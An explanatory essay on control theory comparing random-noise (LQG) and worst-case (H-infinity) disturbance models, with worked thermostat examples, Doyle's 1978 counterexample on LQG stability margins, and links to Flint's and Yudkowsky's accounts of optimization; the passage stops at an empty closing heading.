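# Worst-Case and Random Disturbances: Two Ways to Model an Agent's Environment

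## A system that holds a target under disturbance

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that deals with keeping a system near a target while outside influences push it away. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees while people open windows and clouds cover the sun, and an autopilot holds a boat on a compass heading while gusts and currents turn the bow. Predicting how well such a system will hold its target, or building a better one, requires assuming something about these influences. Control theorists have mostly modelled them either as random noise with known statistics or as the moves of an opponent who always picks the most harmful move. The two assumptions lead to different controllers and different guarantees. They also bear on the question, from the study of artificial intelligence, of how to describe and perhaps measure how strongly a system steers its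 surroundings towards a goal.

### The parts of a control loop

Engineers call the thing under control the *plant*. For a thermostat, the plant is the room. The *state* of the plant, written x, is the list of numbers that describes its condition at a given moment. One number is enough for a room, the temperature minus the target, so x = 0 means the room is at the target and x = −2 means it is two degrees too cold. The *controller* is the rule that turns sensor readings into a control action, written u, which here is the heat the thermostat adds or withholds relative to the heater's usual output. A *disturbance*, written w, is any input to the plant that the controller does not choose, such as draughts, sunshine or a crowd of guests.

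A plant and a controller form a *closed loop* when the controller's action depends on the plant's state. A heater on a timer does not form one with the room, because it delivers the same heat whatever the room's temperature.

The simplest plant worth studying has one equation:

x' = −x + u + w

Here x' is the rate at which x changes. The term −x stands for the leak. If the heater's usual output exactly balances the heat that escapes at the target temperature, then a room that is too warm loses more heat than it gains and cools down, and a room that is too cold warms up. (The unit of time is whatever makes the leak rate equal to 1.) The simplest sensible controller pushes back in proportion to the error, u = −kx, where k, the gain, sets how hard it pushes. Putting that into the equation gives the closed loop:

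x' = −(1 + k)x + w

### One knock, or a push that never stops

Suppose someone opens the front door for a minute on a winter night and then shuts it. The room is now several degrees too cold, but w is back to zero, so x decays as e^(−(1+k)t). With no controller (k = 0), the room recovers 95 per cent of the lost temperature in 3 units of time. With k = 4, it takes 0.6. The controller speeds up the recovery, but the room eventually recovers fully in either case, however large the drop was.

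A window left ajar all night instead pushes with constant strength w = −1. The state settles where the pushes balance, at x = w/(1 + k), which is one degree too cold without a controller and 0.2 degrees too cold with k = 4. Raising the gain k shrinks the error but takes more control effort, and no finite gain brings the error to zero. A common way to account for both error and effort is a running cost that adds the squared error to the squared action, x² + u². Under this steady push, the running cost is 1 with k = 0, 0.5 with k = 1, and 0.68 with k = 4. At k = 4 the room is closer to its target, but the heater works much harder.

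A constant push leaves an offset, which an engineer can remove by adding a term to u that accumulates past errors, as a car's cruise control does on a long hill. This works because a constant push is predictable. A push that changes unpredictably keeps disturbing the state, and the engineer can guarantee only that the state stays near the target.

How near has an exact answer for this plant. If w never exceeds some size D in either direction, then

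|x(t)| ≤ e^(−(1+k)t) |x(0)| + D/(1 + k)

The effect of the starting error fades, leaving only the effect of the continuing disturbance. If k = 4, D = 1 and the room starts five degrees off target, it is within 0.24 degrees of the target after one unit of time and within about 0.2 from then on. Eduardo Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the same two-part bound for every linear system that is stable when left alone, and uses it to build a general property for nonlinear systems, called input-to-state stability.

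### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a closely related account of what it means for anything, whether a program or a team of builders, to optimize. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, despite perturbations along the way. The system includes both the engine and the object it acts on, such as a thermostat and its room, so the definition doesn't require deciding which part does the optimizing.

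His opening example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1.0, computes the slope of (x² − 2)² at that guess, moves a small step downhill, and repeats. If someone pauses the program in a debugger and overwrites the current guess, the later steps correct the error, and the program eventually prints the same digits. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. A construction crew also recovers from disturbances. If a vandal takes down some walls at night, the crew rebuilds them the next day. Billiard balls and satellites don't recover. Moving one ball changes where all of them come to rest, and a satellite pushed out of its orbit stays in the new one.

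The square-root program's basin is smaller than Flint assumes, because not every number the computer can represent is a valid start. From −1 the program converges to minus the square root of two. From any start beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last and the guess grows without bound. Flint writes that a system pushed outside its basin "dies".

He grades optimizing systems by the number of dimensions along which they tolerate interference, and then asks, "What magnitude perturbation can the system absorb along these dimensions?" A self-driving car may cope with being set down on a different street but fail if someone alters a few registers in its computer's memory. Moving the car changes the state, whereas rewriting its memory changes the controller. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) uses separate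 terms for tolerating each kind of interference, defining robustness as a system's ability to withstand changes in its own parameters and resilience as its ability to reject noise. In control theory, a disturbance w acts on the state and leaves the controller's rule unchanged.

### Is "despite perturbations" redundant?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued in a review of Flint's essay that the last clause of his definition is "redundant". If every point of the basin leads to the target, a perturbation that keeps the system inside the basin only moves it to another point that leads to the target. Without that clause, the definition describes an ordinary attractor, a long-established concept in the study of dynamical systems.

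She is right about single knocks, because the future of an undisturbed system depends only on its present state. A past knock matters only through the state it left the system in. The same is true of any finite number of knocks, provided none of them carries the state over the rim. Nearly all of Flint's examples are of this kind: one overwritten variable, one night of vandalism, a ball that someone picks up and puts down elsewhere in its valley.

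The argument fails for a push that never stops, because it relies on the undisturbed rule taking over again after the perturbation. The room with the open window stays inside its basin all night, since its basin is every temperature, but it still does not reach its target. The same thing happens in the square-root program if the intruder adds 0.001 to the guess after every step instead of overwriting it once. The guess then settles near 1.473, where the downhill step and the nudge cancel out, instead of 1.414.

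An error of that sort can be arbitrarily large even when the system never leaves its basin of attraction, as an example from Sontag shows. The plant x' = −arctan(x) + w returns to zero from every starting point when w is zero, so its basin is the whole real line. But the pull back towards zero never exceeds π/2, about 1.57. A constant push of 1 holds the state at 1.56, a push of 1.5 holds it at 14.1, and a push of 1.6 makes it grow without bound.

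Kosoy's point has an exact version for disturbances that last but die out, under an extra condition. *A Remark on the Converging-Input Converging-State Property* proves that if the disturbance fades to zero and the state keeps returning to some closed, bounded region inside the basin, then the state converges to the target. Without that condition, the state can diverge as the disturbance fades to zero, even in some systems whose basin is the whole space. Sontag's proof also gives a weaker guarantee for disturbances that do not fade. For any closed, bounded region of starting points inside the basin and any tolerance, there is a disturbance level small enough that the state comes within that tolerance of the target and stays there.

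So "despite perturbations" is redundant for isolated knocks but adds a condition for persistent ones. Flint's question about magnitude also has no single answer for a given system, because the answer depends on how long the disturbance lasts. Consider the plant x' = −x + x³ + w, which behaves like a ball in a valley whose edges lie at −1 and 1. If a single knock moves the ball from the bottom to 0.9, it rolls back. A constant push of 0.2 holds the ball at 0.21. A constant push of 0.4 takes it over the edge, because the restoring force inside the valley is at most 0.385.

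The timing of knocks matters as much as their size. Two knocks of 0.6 in the same direction are harmless if they are far apart. If the second arrives within 0.54 units of time of the first, the ball has not yet rolled back to 0.4, and the second knock pushes it out. If a coin toss decides the direction of each knock, two in quick succession expel the ball half the time. Someone who wants the ball out and chooses the timing and direction of the knocks expels it every time. So even for knocks of the same size, the valley's tolerance depends on whether they are random or chosen by an adversary.

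Kosoy's larger objection was that a ball in a valley satisfies the definition, and so would a pandemic, though neither is an agent in her sense. Such an agent can steer any of a class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and that requires learning. She also prefers a graded scale of outcomes to a target set that the system either reaches or misses. The research group Dovetail, on its wiki page *Defining optimization*, counts attractors as optimizers, but dull ones, and places agents in a more interesting class. It also notes that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted. The dull cases are useful for studying disturbances because their equations are short enough to solve.

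### Optimization measured in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, had proposed a graded scale twelve years before Flint's essay. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an outcome and from a ranking of outcomes by how much the optimizer prefers them. He then asks how probable an outcome at least that good would be if nothing were optimizing, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. Suppose the thermostat has the room within a tenth of a degree of its target at dawn, and that with the thermostat disconnected the room would come that close on one night in 2048. The thermostat's optimization power is then

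−log₂(1/2048) = log₂(2048) = 11 bits

Each further bit halves the chance of doing as well by luck. His earlier essay *Optimization* (2008) gives 20 bits as the power needed to hit a one-in-a-million target.

Flint says the two approaches differ in emphasis, with his focusing on whether a system still reaches its target when something interferes and Yudkowsky's on how improbable the final configuration is. Yudkowsky also considers disturbances. He remarks that describing a system in terms of optimization works better than explaining it mechanically when perturbing the system spoils our predictions of its intermediate steps but not of where it ends up. Still, applied to the same room, the two approaches require different facts about the weather.

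Answering Flint's question means finding the largest size D such that the closed loop holds its target against every disturbance up to D. How often a draught of a given strength occurs doesn't matter. If there is one draught within the limit that the thermostat can't handle, the limit is too high, even if such a draught comes once in a thousand years. This is the same as modelling disturbances as an opponent's choices, although no opponent is mentioned.

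Calculating the "one night in 2048" figure, by contrast, requires knowing how the room's temperature would vary with the thermostat disconnected, and so how often each pattern of draughts occurs. The random model supplies those frequencies. Yudkowsky does not require this model, because his baseline can be any measure over outcomes, including a count of possible configurations that ignores the weather. But when a plant is constantly disturbed, the spread of outcomes without a controller comes largely from the disturbances, so the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the probabilities of the disturbances.

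Draughts don't respond to what a thermostat does, so long weather records can supply their frequencies. Past records are unreliable if a neighbour who wants the room cold watches the thermostat to learn when opening a window will do the most damage, because the pattern changes whenever the controller does. Many environments contain competitors, attackers or other AI systems that can act like this neighbour. Which model of disturbance fits an environment that contains other optimizers? If the worst-case model sometimes fits, what happens to a measurement in bits whose baseline assumed random disturbances?

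## Random disturbances and the best average: LQG control

Engineers who model disturbances as random usually give two reasons. They can measure the statistics of disturbances such as draughts, and a machine that runs for years meets so many disturbances that its total cost depends on its average performance. Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control engineer, worked out both points on paper machines. *Computer Control of a Paper Machine* (Åström, 1967) applied the theory to an industrial process and gave particular attention to modelling the disturbances mathematically.

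A later survey, *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (Åström, 1975), explains why a smaller average error saves money. A customer accepts a batch if no more than a given fraction of it falls outside the agreed limits. Suppose at most 2.5 per cent of the paper may weigh less than 60 grams per square metre. If the weight varies with a standard deviation of 2 grams, the mill has to aim for about 64 grams. A controller that halves the standard deviation lets the mill aim for 62, which saves about 3 per cent of the pulp.

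Engineers estimate the disturbance statistics by varying the plant's control input, recording the output, and fitting one model to the plant's response and another to the variation that the input doesn't explain. Åström found that random models were often adequate if they allowed for slow drift, but added that engineers must also prepare for an occasional big disturbance. He reported that models fitted this way predicted closed-loop performance very accurately for paper machines, a pilot distillation column, the indoor climate of buildings and a supertanker's autopilot. These results are good evidence for the random model in environments where nothing reacts to the controller.

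### White noise and the first-order example

The standard random model is *white noise*, a disturbance whose values at different times are independent, so its past doesn't help predict its future. It is roughly a rapid series of small kicks. Suppose a kick of 0.1 degrees hits the room 100 times per unit of time, and a coin toss decides the direction of each. The kicks mostly cancel, so their sum over one unit of time has a standard deviation of 1 degree, compared with a total of 10 degrees if they all went the same way. White noise of unit intensity is the limit of this process as the kicks get smaller and more frequent while the standard deviation of their sum stays at 1. Engineers represent a disturbance with some memory, such as wind, by passing white noise through an equation that smooths it.

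Under white noise, the state of the closed loop x' = −(1 + k)x + w never settles, but its variance does. The kicks add variance at a rate of 1 per unit of time, and the closed loop removes it at a rate of 2(1 + k) times the current variance. The two balance when the variance is 1/(2(1 + k)). Since u = −kx, the running cost x² + u² equals (1 + k²)x², and so

average cost = (1 + k²) / (2(1 + k))

The average cost is 0.5 with no control, 0.5 at k = 1, and 1.7 at k = 4. It is smallest when k² + 2k − 1 = 0, which gives k = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The average cost there is also about 0.414.

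The best gain under the steady push from the open window was 1, more than twice the best gain under white noise. Effort against a steady push continues to help because the push is still there a moment later. Each white-noise disturbance is over before the controller can respond, so the controller can only speed up a recovery that the leak would complete anyway.

### The Riccati equation

Trying every k works for one state, but a plant with ten states and three actuators has thirty gains to choose. The general method starts from a simpler question, which is how much it costs to recover from a single knock. Let Sx² be the total cost of bringing the state back from x when no further disturbance arrives and the controller acts as well as possible. At each moment the running cost must equal the rate at which the remaining cost falls, so for the best action

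x² + u² + 2Sx(−x + u) = 0

and for any other action the left side is positive. The left side is smallest at u = −Sx, so S is also the best gain. Substituting u = −Sx gives

1 − 2S − S² = 0

and S = 0.414, as before. This is the *Riccati equation* for the example. With many states, S becomes a matrix and so does the equation, and solving it yields all the gains at once.

A random kick of size ε from the noise moves the state from x to x + ε and raises the remaining cost by S(2xε + ε²). The 2xε term averages to zero because the direction of the kick doesn't depend on x. The ε² terms add up to 1 per unit of time, so the noise adds S, or 0.414, to the cost per unit of time. Mitter (1996) points out in *Filtering and Stochastic Control*, a history of the theory, that the best controller is therefore the same with noise as without it, although the cost is not. An opponent who always kicked the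 state away from the target would make 2xε positive every time, and the argument would fail.

Noise makes feedback more valuable. If the starting temperature is known and there are no disturbances, a heater on a timer can deliver exactly the same heat as the best controller. Random disturbances soon make the timer's schedule wrong.

### Estimating the state

So far the controller has measured x exactly. A real sensor reads y = x + v, where v is measurement noise. If v is white, the rule u = −ky would pass all of it on to the heater, and the average squared effort would be infinite. The controller therefore needs an estimate of x that is smoother than y.

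The *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published around 1960 and which engineers on the Apollo moon programme soon took up, provides one. It runs a copy of the plant's equation alongside the plant and corrects the copy whenever the readings disagree with it:

x̂' = −x̂ + u + K(y − x̂)

Here x̂ is the estimate. If K is too large, the estimate follows the sensor's noise, and if K is too small, it is slow to register kicks to the plant. The error e = x − x̂ obeys

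e' = −(1 + K)e + w − Kv

When both noises have unit intensity, the variance of the error is (1 + K²)/(2(1 + K)). This is the formula for the average cost with K in place of k, so the best K is also 0.414. The same correspondence between estimation and control holds in general, and each has its own Riccati equation.

The action u moves the plant and the copy by the same amount, so it cancels out of the error equation, and no choice of action makes the estimate better or worse. An engineer can therefore design the filter without considering control, design the gain as if the state were visible, and then apply the gain to the estimate. Mitter calls this result the separation theorem and notes that economists had discussed a related principle, certainty equivalence, in the late 1950s.

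In the example, the resulting average cost is 0.485, of which 0.414 comes from estimation error and 0.071 from steering the estimate towards zero. With no control the average cost is 0.5, so with a sensor this noisy the best possible controller reduces it by only 3 per cent.

The combination of filter and gain is *LQG control*, named after its linear plant, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Åström notes that the Gaussian assumption matters less than it seems. If the noise is Gaussian, no controller has a lower average cost, and if it isn't, the same controller is still the best linear one. Linearity matters much more. For a nonlinear plant, the optimal controller generally has to track a probability distribution over the possible states, and he wrote that the nonlinear theory had therefore found no practical applications. Michael Athans, an MIT professor and leading advocate of LQG, avoided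 this problem by using LQG for small corrections. In *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, Athans (1972) presented it as a way to keep a nonlinear, uncertain plant close to a desired course.

### A submarine and a fighter

By 1975 some of these designs were going wrong. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount a classified study of an LQG controller for a Trident submarine. Athans was a consultant on the study. In simulations with moderately rough seas, the controller made the submarine surface unexpectedly.

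The other case was the F-8C Crusader, a fighter that NASA was using to test digital flight control. In *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft*, Athans, Greene and colleagues modelled the wind as smoothed white noise with a strength of 15 feet per second, typical of cumulus clouds. The aircraft responds very differently at different speeds and altitudes, so they designed one LQG controller for each flight condition. The system ran several of these at once and blended their commands according to how well each one's filter was predicting the sensor readings. The team admitted that this broke many of the theory's assumptions, but called the overall performance in simulations very good. However, the simulations they presented included no wind, and tested only how the aircraft recovered from a single disturbance, starting a few degrees out of line.

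A later paper on the same project, from 1977, was less favorable. Safonov and Fan quote its conclusion that the study had exposed "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a need for common sense in modifying designs based on pure theory. They blame both failures on inadequate attention to stability margins. Safonov helped develop the theory of those margins, so this is a participant's view. Some of the F-8C's trouble may also have come from the blending rather than from LQG itself. But a mathematical result published in 1978 confirmed the weakness they describe.

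### Stability margins

A *gain margin* is how much more or less strongly a plant can respond than its model before the closed loop becomes unstable. Let m be the ratio of the true response to the modelled one, so m = 1.1 for a heater that delivers 10 per cent more heat than the designer expected.

When the controller can read the whole state, minimizing a quadratic cost guarantees large stability margins. For example, the plant x' = x + u + w runs away from zero without control. With cost qx² + u², its Riccati equation is q + 2S − S² = 0, so the best control is u = −kx with k = 1 + √(1 + q), which is more than 2 for any positive q. If the actuator applies m times the commanded input, the closed loop is x' = (1 − mk)x + w, which is stable whenever m is above 1/k. The actuator can therefore lose half its strength, or gain any amount, without causing instability.

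According to Safonov and Fan, Athans's student P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that the same limits hold in general, even when the strengths of several actuators vary at once. In *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, Safonov and Athans (1977) extended the result to a much wider range of errors in the plant model. One consequence is a *phase margin* of 60 degrees, meaning each actuator's response can lag by up to a sixth of a cycle at any frequency without destabilizing the system.

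### Doyle's counterexample

John Doyle, then working for the engineering company Honeywell, asked whether any such guarantee survives when a Kalman filter supplies the state. The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is three words long: "There are none." His proof is a plant with two states, only one of which the sensor reads:

x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂' = x₂ + u + w

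y = x₁ + v

The sensor noise v has unit intensity, w has intensity σ, and the running cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Solving the two Riccati equations gives the control law u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and a filter that corrects both of its estimates by d(y − x̂₁), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

The closed loop has four variables, the two states and their two estimates. Apart from the noise, its motion is a combination of terms of the form e^(st), where the values of s are the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. The motion dies out only if every root has a negative real part, and that requires every coefficient of the polynomial to be positive. Tu, who works through the example in full, derives the polynomial for a plant whose actuator is m times as strong as the model says. Its constant term is

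1 + (1 − m)df

This term equals 1 when the model is exact. At q = σ = 1, d and f are both 4.24, so df is 17.9 and the term becomes negative when m exceeds 1.056. If the actuator is weaker than expected, a different stability condition fails at m = 0.921. An LQG controller that is optimal for this plant therefore becomes unstable if the actuator is 6 per cent stronger or 8 per cent weaker than the designer assumed.

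Larger values of q and σ shrink the stability margin. With both at 10,000, an actuator that is 0.01 per cent too strong makes the loop unstable. Doyle remarked that designers had often tried to improve a design by giving control effort a low weight or assuming a lot of noise, and in his example both shrink the margins. Smaller values hardly help, because d and f are always above 4, so the loop always becomes unstable if the actuator's strength rises by more than 6.25 per cent. A controller that could read both states of the same plant would stay stable for any m above 2/f, which is 0.47 at q = 1, with no upper limit.

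The trouble comes from the step that made the separation theorem work, in which the action u cancels out of the estimation error. This happens only if u moves the plant and the filter's copy by the same amount. If the actuator is stronger than modeled, the plant receives an extra push of (m − 1)u that the copy does not. Unlike white noise, this disturbance depends on what the controller has just done, and when d and f are large, the controller's response makes it grow. An average over independent random disturbances does not include any disturbance of this kind, so minimizing that average gives no protection against it.

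Doyle drew a modest practical conclusion, that designers must check the margins of each LQG design separately.

### The noise model as a tuning knob

Sigurd Skogestad, a control engineer in Norway, wrote to Doyle that LQG now seems to be in use almost everywhere, repackaged as model predictive control, which recomputes the best sequence of actions at every step. He heard little mention of the robustness problem and wondered whether it had "disappeared" because engineers who choose reasonable weights rarely meet it. But when reviewers of his papers say that model predictive control has proven stability, he replies that most of the proofs assume perfect measurement of every state, and he cites Doyle's example to show what can happen otherwise.

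To see how unusual the example is, he computed its margins numerically. The noise seemed odd to him because a single disturbance w enters both states at the same moment. He tried the more common assumption that the disturbance enters only where the actuator does, in the equation for x₂, and then raised its assumed intensity. All the designs below have q = 1 except the last, which does not use a quadratic cost.

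| Design | Lowest stable m | Highest stable m | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG, Doyle's noise, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9° |
| LQG, noise at the actuator, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9° |
| LQG, noise at the actuator, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51° |
| LQG, noise at the actuator, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 | 61° |
| Both states measured, no filter | 0.47 | no limit | 62° |
| Skogestad's simple PID controller | 0.33 | no limit | 46° |

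(A PID controller adds up terms proportional to the error, its accumulated past and its rate of change.) Moving the noise has almost no effect by itself, but also raising its intensity by a factor of a million or more restores nearly all the robustness of a controller that measures both states. Doyle had proposed adding fictitious noise when designing the filter at the end of his note. A systematic version of this, called loop transfer recovery, became popular with practising engineers in the 1980s.

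The plant and the gusts that hit it are the same in every row of the table. An engineer sets σ to a million, without having measured that value, so that the filter relies more on the sensor and less on its model of the plant. Errors in the model then do less harm. The noise statistics, which in Åström's account came from experiments on the plant, are now parameters that the designer adjusts until the margins are acceptable.

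Designing the controller around stronger actuator noise raises the average cost if the original statistics were the true ones. At q = σ = 1, the average cost in Doyle's example is 21 plus 17.9 times the variance of the error in estimating x₁ + x₂. For the optimal LQG controller, that variance is 21 and the average cost is about 400. For the controller designed around actuator noise of intensity 10⁶, the variance is about 13,400 and the average cost about 240,000, some 600 times as much, because its filter follows the sensor so closely that it passes the sensor's noise on to the actuator. The increase would be far smaller with a less noisy sensor. With either sensor, though, the controller no longer minimizes the average cost under the disturbances the plant actually meets, and minimizing that cost was the original argument for LQG.

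It can be hard to tell whether tuning an LQG controller has worked. Carl-Fredrik Lindberg of Uppsala University objected to a textbook example in which LQG performed poorly, and designed an alternative LQG controller that responded well. *You are not fair with LQG!*, a note on Skogestad's website, originally conceded the point and added that a good engineer can probably make any method work on a plant with one input and one output. A correction from May 2005 withdrew the concession because Lindberg's changes had improved only the response to a new target. The part of his controller that deals with disturbances was identical to the textbook's and just as fragile.

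## Disturbance as an opponent: H-infinity control

The disturbance that destabilised Doyle's plant came from the controller's own action, so no record of gusts and sensor errors would have contained it. Engineers who prefer the worst-case model expect such surprises. They argue that a designer can rarely list everything that might disturb a plant, let alone how often each disturbance occurs, so a controller's guarantee should hold for every disturbance up to a given size. The designer decides only how to measure size. The guarantee then covers gusts, faults, modelling errors and deliberate interference, including kinds nobody has thought of.

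A guarantee that holds against an opponent who picks the most harmful disturbance of a given size holds against every disturbance of that size, so the designer need not assume that real disturbances such as wind are hostile. The game is a way of calculating the controller. As Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings point out in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* (2025), the controller and the disturbance do not play it in a running plant. They list helicopters, engines, distillation columns and nuclear reactors among the applications.

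### From pursuit games to H-infinity

In the 1940s the Soviet scientist Bulgakov asked how far a disturbance of limited strength could drive a system from its target by a given time. In the early 1960s Gadzhiev and Stikhin, also in the Soviet Union, turned this problem into a game by adding a controller that works against the disturbance. Gadzhiev limited the total energy of the disturbance, and Stikhin limited its size at each moment. Dorato and Drenick brought these ideas to Western engineers in 1964, according to the history in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026).

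Other researchers arrived at the same mathematics by studying problems with a real opponent. In 1965, Ho, Bryson and Baron published a linear version of the pursuit game, in which one player chases another. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, credits them with the first study of games that have linear equations of motion and quadratic costs.

Progress then stalled. In their lecture *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*, Rawlings and Mannini (2025) attribute this to a difficulty that Hans Witsenhausen described in 1968, that "a global minimax need not be a local minimax". A common way to solve an optimisation problem is to improve a guess by small steps until none helps, but in a worst-case problem this can miss the answer.

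In 1981 George Zames restated the problem in terms of frequencies, asking how far feedback can reduce the largest amplification that any disturbance receives. The first general solutions required several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989) replaced them with two Riccati equations and a controller that has no more states than the plant, much as in LQG. *H∞-optimal control and related minimax design problems* (Başar and Bernhard, 1991) developed the whole subject as a game.

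### The worst-case gain

The usual measure of a disturbance's size is its energy, the integral of w² over time. A push of strength 1 that lasts 10 units of time has energy 10, and one of strength 2 that lasts as long has energy 40. The harm is the total cost, the integral of x² + u². The *worst-case gain* of a closed loop that starts at its target is the largest value, over all disturbances of finite energy, of

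√(total cost / disturbance energy)

For a linear loop, the responses to sine waves are enough to find it. If w oscillates at frequency ω, the loop x' = −(1 + k)x + w produces, in the long run, a cost per unit of disturbance energy of

(1 + k²) / (ω² + (1 + k)²)

The gain is largest at ω = 0, because the room has time to respond fully to a slow disturbance, whereas the effects of a fast one mostly cancel. The worst-case gain is therefore √(1 + k²)/(1 + k). It is 1 with no control, 0.765 at the LQG gain k = 0.414, and 0.825 at k = 4. It is smallest at k = 1, where it equals 1/√2, or 0.707.

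That is also the best gain against the window left ajar all night, since a constant push is the slowest possible disturbance. A push that never ends has infinite energy, so no admissible disturbance reaches 0.707. A constant push that stops after 10 units of time reaches 0.689, and one that stops after 100 reaches 0.705.

The LQG criterion uses the same curve. White noise contains every frequency in equal strength, so the average cost under white noise is the area under the curve (divided by 2π). LQG control minimizes this area, while *H-infinity control* minimizes the peak. The name comes from the Hardy space H∞, a collection of bounded functions. Doyle and colleagues describe the two criteria as following from different assumptions about the signals. The area is the right measure if the disturbance has a fixed, known spectrum, and the peak is right if the disturbance can be any signal within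 a size limit.

### Turning a gain into a game

For a plant with many states, finding the smallest possible peak takes a search. The engineer picks a value of γ, tests whether any controller achieves a gain of at most γ, and then raises or lowers it. The condition to test is that for every disturbance w,

∫ (x² + u² − γ²w²) dt ≤ 0

when the state starts at zero. This integral is the score of the game. The controller tries to make it small and the opponent tries to make it large. The opponent gains whatever cost the plant incurs, and pays γ² for each unit of energy spent. *hinf optimal control dynamic games* (2018), a set of notes on Başar and Bernhard's method, points out that w is now unconstrained. A price on energy has replaced the limit on it.

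The solution follows the same steps as the Riccati equation for LQG. Let Px² be the score still to come from state x if both players play as well as possible. At each moment the running score and the change in Px² must then add up to zero:

x² + u² − γ²w² + 2Px(−x + u + w) = 0

The controller makes the left side smallest with u = −Px. The opponent makes it largest with w = (P/γ²)x, a push away from the target in proportion to how far off the state already is. Substituting both gives the game's Riccati equation:

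1 − 2P − P² + P²/γ² = 0

The last term, which the LQG equation lacks, comes from the opponent. When γ is less than 1, the equation can have two positive solutions, and the smaller one is the value of the game.

A rearrangement shows why the controller's guarantee holds. Whatever u and w are,

x² + u² − γ²w² = (u + Px)² − γ²(w − (P/γ²)x)² − d(Px²)/dt

If u = −Px, the first square on the right is zero. The second square never raises the score. Over any stretch of time that starts at the target, the last term adds up to −P times the final x², which is never positive. So the score is at most zero for every w. Doyle and colleagues build their proof on the general form of this identity.

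The argument holds whether or not the opponent plays well, or even exists. It also holds when w depends on the controller's actions, so the guarantee covers the fault in Doyle's example. If an actuator is m times as strong as the model says, the extra push (m − 1)u has an energy of at most (m − 1)² times the total cost. With γ = 0.707, the total cost is at most a fixed amount for the starting error plus half the energy of the push. If (m − 1)² is less than 2, which means m is between −0.41 and 2.41, these bounds keep the total cost finite and the state returns to the target.

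The loop is stable for every m above −1. The guaranteed range is narrower because the guarantee also covers errors that lag or vary over time, as long as their energy stays within the same proportion of the cost. But it covers only disturbances that enter the plant where w does, which here is also where u enters. If u entered elsewhere, the designer would have to add a disturbance at the actuator to the model to get any guarantee about actuator errors.

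The same identity also applies to disturbances that never stop. Starting at x₀ adds at most Px₀² to the total cost. Averaged over a long time, this amount becomes negligible, so the average cost is at most γ² times the average of w². For the open window, with w = −1 throughout and γ² = 0.5, this bound is 0.5, which equals the running cost at k = 1.

### The example at different values of γ

Solving the Riccati equation for the first-order example gives

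P = 1 / (1 + √(2 − 1/γ²))

which requires 1/γ² to be at most 2, so γ must be at least 0.707.

| γ used in the design | Controller | Worst disturbance | Motion when both play their strategies | Worst-case gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | u = −x | w = 2x | x' = 0 | 0.707 |
| 1 | u = −0.5x | w = 0.5x | x' = −x | 0.745 |
| no limit | u = −0.414x | w = 0 | x' = −1.414x | 0.765 |

At γ = 1 the opponent cancels the controller's pull, and only the leak brings the room back. At γ = 0.707 the penalty on the opponent's energy is smaller, and the opponent cancels the leak as well. The state then stays constant, so the push w = 2x does too, and the worst disturbance is again the open window. As γ grows, the penalty drives the opponent's push toward zero, and the controller approaches the LQG controller. Doyle and colleagues show that this holds for their H-infinity controller in general.

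The game has no solution when γ is below 0.707. At γ = 0.6, for instance, P becomes infinite when the game lasts 2.74 units of time. In any longer game, the opponent can raise the score without limit, whatever the controller does.

Designers don't usually use the smallest possible γ. *Imperfect Information Game for a Simple Pursuit-Evasion Problem* (Or, Ben-Asher and Yaesh) recommends keeping a safety margin above it. The paper simulates a pursuer with a noisy sensor chasing a target, and compares a γ just above the minimum with a larger one, using 500 runs for each setting. The smaller γ produced a smaller average miss every time. Against a target moving at constant speed the miss was 0.34 metres instead of 0.46, and against a weaving target it was 0.27 instead of 0.33, though the pursuer used three times as much control effort. The simulated targets followed preset paths rather than the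 worst-case strategy, so the results show how the designs perform against ordinary targets.

### A noisy sensor

When the controller reads y = x + v, the opponent chooses v as well as w and is penalized for the energy of both. A controller with worst-case gain below γ exists if the control Riccati equation and a matching equation for estimation both have suitable solutions, and the product of those solutions is less than γ². In the example the two equations are identical, so the last condition is P < γ, which holds when γ is above √3 − 1, or about 0.732. As γ decreases, this condition fails before the Riccati equations stop having suitable solutions, as Doyle and colleagues expect in most problems.

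Unlike a Kalman filter, this filter includes an estimate of the worst disturbance in its copy of the plant, as though the opponent were playing (P/γ²)x at every moment. Its correction gain also depends on the cost, whereas a Kalman filter produces the same state estimate however the controller uses it. As γ falls towards 0.732, the correction gain grows without limit, the estimate approaches the sensor reading, and the controller approaches u = −0.732y.

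With white sensor noise, such an unfiltered rule was unusable and the sensor was almost useless. Against the opponent, the same sensor allows the worst-case gain to fall from 1 to 0.732 with no filtering. White noise has unlimited power because it is equally strong at all frequencies, however high. By contrast, every unit of energy in v counts against the opponent, who gains nothing extra by making v oscillate quickly. With u = −0.732y, the opponent can reach the worst-case gain of 0.732 at any frequency.

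### What the opponent can see, spend and want

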